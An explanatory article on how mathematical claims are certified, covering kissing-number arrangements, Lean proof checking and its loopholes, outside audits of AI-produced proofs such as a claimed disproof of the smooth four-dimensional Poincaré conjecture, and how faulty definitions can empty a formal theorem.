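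The agents could also use the distances to improve an arrangement that wasn't yet valid. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026) explains that the platform added up how much each pair of balls overlapped, so a score of zero meant a valid arrangement.

However, a score that a computer rounds to zero doesn't prove that the balls don't overlap, because they might still do so very slightly. If the centres are at distance 1 from the origin, the dot product of any two must be at most 0.5 to avoid overlap. In one of Takhanov and Yun's arrangements in 26 dimensions, some pairs reach about 0.49999998. They therefore calculated strict limits on the rounding errors. Researchers later found versions of the 604-ball arrangement with exact coordinates.

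Some arrangements are too large to check pair by pair. *Improved lower bounds for the kissing number in dimensions 49 to 61* (2026) mentions one in 48 dimensions with 52,416,000 balls, which form about 1.4 quadrillion pairs. Their centres are the nonzero points closest to the origin in a lattice, a regular grid in which the difference between any two points is also a grid point. No two centres can be closer to each other than they are to the origin, because their difference would then be a nonzero grid point even closer to the origin. This argument replaces all the comparisons, although someone still has to prove that the grid has no closer nonzero points.

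A drawing may still help people find an arrangement. The best one in 24 dimensions has 196,560 points. Takhanov and Yun put it on the equator of a sphere in 25 dimensions, with the new coordinate as height. They then replaced 496 of the points with two copies each, one at height h and one at height −h, and added the two poles. A drawing of a globe shows the idea, and the dot products settle the height:

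- A copy and the nearer pole have dot product h, so h can be at most 1/2.
- The two copies of one point have dot product 1 − 2h², so h must be at least 1/2.

At exactly 1/2, every other pair also passes, because the 496 points were already far enough apart. The total is 196,560 − 496 + 992 + 2 = 197,058. Yang and colleagues have since reached 197,580 with an autonomous AI system.

### Claims that no list of points can certify

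The 604 points prove that the kissing number in 11 dimensions is at least 604, but they don't rule out 605. The best upper limit listed in *Conic optimization for extremal geometry* is 868. Proving an upper limit requires an argument that covers every possible arrangement.

Such an argument can be short. Suppose N arrows of length 1 point away from one another, so that the dot product of any two is at most −c, for some positive c. The squared length of their sum can't be negative, and it is at most N − N(N − 1)c. So N is at most 1 + 1/c. With c = 1/4, there can be at most five arrows, whether the space has four dimensions or 4,096. Kissing arrangements allow dot products up to +1/2, so mathematicians need more elaborate inequalities to bound the number of arrows.

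Most proofs about high-dimensional shapes are long, and people make mistakes when they check long proofs. Proof-checking software can check them instead. For example, Keller's conjecture and the nine-dimensional counterexample to Borsuk's conjecture have computer-checked proofs.

### How Lean checks a small theorem

Leonardo de Moura started Lean, a widely used proof checker, in 2013. The following lines prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even.

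```
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem even_add_even (m n : Nat) (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
    IsEven (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

1. The first line is a definition. It says that n is even if there is a whole number k with n = 2k.

2. The next two lines are the statement. For any m and n, if m is even and n is even, then m + n is even.

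3. The rest is the proof. It takes a number a with m = 2a and a number b with n = 2b, and offers a + b as half of m + n. The command `omega` runs a program that proves the remaining arithmetic, 2a + 2b = 2(a + b).

4. Lean expands these lines into a full proof, in which every step applies a definition, an axiom or an earlier theorem. A small core program, the *kernel*, checks each step and accepts the theorem only if all of them are valid. If the proof had offered a × b instead, Lean would have reported an error.

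Only the kernel has to be reliable, because it would reject an invalid step even if `omega` contained a bug or an AI system had written the proof by trial and error. To guard against errors in the kernel, programmers have written several independent versions in different languages. Lean's developers (2026) point out that disagreements between these versions expose bugs that no single version would catch.

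Lean also has loopholes that a person must rule out. The word `sorry` makes Lean temporarily accept a gap in a proof. An author can also add axioms, and one such as 0 = 1 would make every statement provable. Reviewers therefore check that a finished proof contains no `sorry` and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. One of these allows picking an element from any nonempty collection.

Lean can check proofs that are too long for anyone to read. According to EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI*, an AI system called Gauss helped translate Maryna Viazovska's proofs about the densest packings of balls in 8 and 24 dimensions into Lean. The 24-dimensional case took over 200,000 lines. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. A person reading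 one line a second for eight hours a day would need more than 450 days to read them. But to know what Lean has verified, a person needs to read only the final statement and the definitions it depends on.

### An exotic sphere in four dimensions

In December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, one of the best-known open problems about four-dimensional shapes. The conjecture is about the four-sphere, the set of all points at distance 1 from the origin in five-dimensional space. In three dimensions, the corresponding set is the surface of a globe.

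Two spaces are *topologically* the same if one can match their points one to one, continuously in both directions. They are *smoothly* the same if some matching is also smooth in both directions, with no corners or infinitely steep places. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference with the rule y = x³, which matches one line with another. The rule is smooth, but its reverse, the cube root, is infinitely steep at zero. The two lines are still smoothly the same, because the rule y = x is smooth in both directions.

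An *exotic* four-sphere is a smooth space that is topologically the same as the four-sphere but not smoothly the same, so every possible smooth matching between the two must fail. Nothing like this happens in three dimensions or fewer, so people have no familiar example to picture. *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) includes an explanation for children that compares an exotic sphere to a wrinkled one that nobody can iron flat. The comparison is misleading if taken literally, because an exotic sphere has no wrinkles. The space around each of its points is as smooth as ordinary four-dimensional space, and it differs from the standard sphere in how these regions fit together.

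Michael Freedman proved in 1982 that any four-dimensional space with the same basic shape (homotopy type) as the four-sphere is topologically the same as it. The smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions is that every such smooth space is also smoothly the same as the four-sphere. A single exotic sphere, which is topologically but not smoothly the same as the four-sphere, would refute it.

Nobody can try every matching, so mathematicians use *invariants*, quantities that must agree if two spaces are smoothly the same. The Yamabe invariant, for example, describes how strongly a space can curve on average. It is positive for the standard four-sphere. According to 新智元's *王炸！OpenAI官宣攻克四维庞加莱猜想，难度比肩黎曼猜想* (2026), one of OpenAI's papers calculates a value of −8√2π, or about −35.5, for an exotic four-sphere. It is easy to see that the two values differ, but calculating the invariant takes a long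 argument.

*OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* (杨, 2026) reports that OpenAI released six papers totaling about 465 pages. The lead paper uses an invariant from knot theory that assigns a collection of algebraic elements to each space. For the standard four-sphere, these are all multiples of a single element, while for the new spaces the collection contains arbitrarily many independent elements.

The Lean proof uses a different method. It counts monopoles, which are solutions of certain equations from mathematical physics, and uses the count to rule out every smooth matching for one particular space. This settles the conjecture, but the proof doesn't cover the wider results of the six papers, including the argument that there are infinitely many exotic four-spheres and the exact Yamabe invariant. Someone who relies only on Lean therefore knows that at least one exotic four-sphere exists, but not how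 many.

### How outsiders checked the proof

新智元 reports that OpenAI hadn't yet run Lean on the proof when it added the files to its public repository. The website "Is it solved?" ran Lean on the proof on 5 December. After 74 minutes, Lean accepted the main theorem, with no gaps marked `sorry` and no axioms beyond the three standard ones.

Go Check Yourself, which audits such results, saved a copy of the release and searched the text of 1,931 Lean files (327,902 lines). It found no `sorry` and no added axioms outside a template file that states the problem. A text search is a weaker test than running Lean, but the saved copy makes it harder for anyone to change the files unnoticed. As of 5 December, the auditors had not yet run the proof themselves, repeated the check with an independent kernel, or read every definition behind the construction.

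They did read the formal statement, whose wording is adapted from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. OpenAI's theorem is that some smooth four-dimensional space can be continuously deformed into the four-sphere, in a loose sense called homotopy equivalence, but is not smoothly the same as the four-sphere.

Mathematicians usually state the conjecture for *closed* spaces, which have no edge and don't go on forever, but the formal statement omits this condition. A missing condition can be a serious problem in a disproof, because the counterexample might violate it. Mathematicians have known since the 1980s about exotic versions of ordinary four-dimensional space, which does go on forever. The omission is harmless here because the proof constructs a space that is topologically the same as the four-sphere, and any such space is closed.

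At least one expert recognised the lead paper's strategy. It uses "lasagna modules", which Kim Morrison had defined with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich while working as a research mathematician. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) was excited that the proof follows a programme they had helped to develop. But Morrison joked that the lasagna route might be "nonsense", because only the monopole route had a Lean proof, and started a project to write one for the lasagna route. A day after the release, other specialists were just beginning to examine the papers, and nobody could have had time to understand all 465 pages.

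### An operator in infinitely many dimensions

Another December 2026 result concerns a space with infinitely many dimensions. A linear operator moves the points of a space while preserving addition and scaling, as a matrix does. A subspace is *invariant* if the operator never moves a point out of it. In a finite-dimensional space with complex coordinates, every matrix has an invariant line through the origin.

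This can fail in infinitely many dimensions. The shift, which turns (x₁, x₂, x₃, …) into (0, x₁, x₂, …), has no invariant line. But the sequences that begin with 0 form an invariant subspace, because the shift always puts a 0 first. The invariant subspace problem is the question of whether every bounded operator on a Hilbert space, the standard infinite-dimensional version of ordinary space, has a closed invariant subspace other than the origin and the whole space.

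The answer to the invariant subspace problem is no. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude that constructs an operator with no nontrivial invariant subspace, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* by Matemáticas y sus fronteras (December 2026). Proof checkers accepted a formal version. Spatial intuition would have suggested the wrong answer, since the answer is yes in every finite number of dimensions above one.

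### How a faulty definition can empty a theorem

A proof checker can't verify that a definition matches what its author meant. Suppose someone wants to prove in Lean that 605 non-overlapping balls of radius 1 cannot all touch another ball of radius 1 in 11 dimensions. They define a kissing arrangement as a set of points at distance 1 from the origin, any two of which are at least 2 apart. The points are the centres of the outer balls, so they should be at distance 2 from the origin. Both numbers in the definition still look reasonable, because each ball has radius 1 and the centres of two touching balls are 2 apart.

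This definition makes the theorem trivial. For two points at distance 1 from the origin, the squared distance is 2 minus twice their dot product. If it is at least 4, the dot product is at most −1. The inequality for arrows that point away from one another, with c = 1, then allows at most two such points. No set of 605 points fits the definition, so Lean would accept a proof that 605 balls are impossible. Every step would be valid, but the theorem would not be about balls. Lean would accept the same proof for 604, although anyone can check an arrangement of 604.

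The best defence is to test the definition on cases with known answers. Six coins around a seventh are a valid arrangement, but this definition rejects them. A person can see this in a sketch, so spatial intuition is useful here even though the theorem is about 11 dimensions. But low-dimensional tests can miss some errors. For example, a definition that measured distances using only the first three coordinates would be correct in two and three dimensions but wrong in 11. Someone should therefore also test the definition on the 220 points in 11 dimensions. Many of these have the same first three coordinates, so a definition with this error would wrongly reject them.

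Reading the proof can also help. The faulty theorem's proof is a few lines long, which should make a mathematician suspicious, since the best known upper limit is 868.

### Whether a checked proof is enough

Mathematicians disagree about how much a proof is worth if nobody has explained it. One recent case concerns *percolation*, in which each link between neighbouring points of an infinite grid is present with probability p. An infinite connected cluster is certain to appear when p is above a critical value, and there is none when p is below it. Mathematicians conjectured that there is also none at the critical value, and had proved this in two dimensions and in more than 10, but not in dimensions 3 to 10.

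In August 2026, an Anthropic employee posted a proof by Claude of the conjecture for three to 10 dimensions, checked in Lean. It builds on a 2024 paper by Gady Kozma and Shahaf Nitzan that reduced the problem to a simpler inequality. Kozma declined to judge the proof before Anthropic published a version that people can read, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Just before news of the proof spread, Hugo Duminil-Copin, who had worked on the conjecture for years, argued that much of the conjecture's value lay in the search for a proof. His failed attempts had produced dozens of ideas that he later used elsewhere.

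Mathematicians who are satisfied with a machine-checked proof can point out that it answers the question asked. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had shown that the equations of fluid flow can break down. Quanta Magazine reports that a check in the proof assistant Lean gave mathematicians confidence that the result is correct. A proof assistant's kernel checks every page of a long proof in the same way, including page 300, where a human reader can overlook an error.

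Kevin Buzzard, who has a grant to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, supports formal checking but distinguishes it from understanding. He said that we learn nothing about mathematics from Claude's version, although it shows what formal checking can now do. Fortune (2026) quotes a stricter standard, under which you understand a result only if you can "make it fit in your brain" well enough to regenerate it from the idea.

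An overseer who only has to decide whether a theorem is true needs only a checked proof, provided that the statement and its definitions are right. Requiring full understanding as well would mean rejecting true results, perhaps for years. But understanding helps people notice when a proof works only because a definition is faulty, and it helps them apply the method to other problems.

People can also start with a checked proof and work towards understanding it. Ahmed Bou-Rabee analysed the percolation proof with the help of language models. He found it clever and technically brilliant but without substantial new ideas. Within a day, he adapted it to a version of the problem in which the points of the grid, rather than the links, are present or absent.
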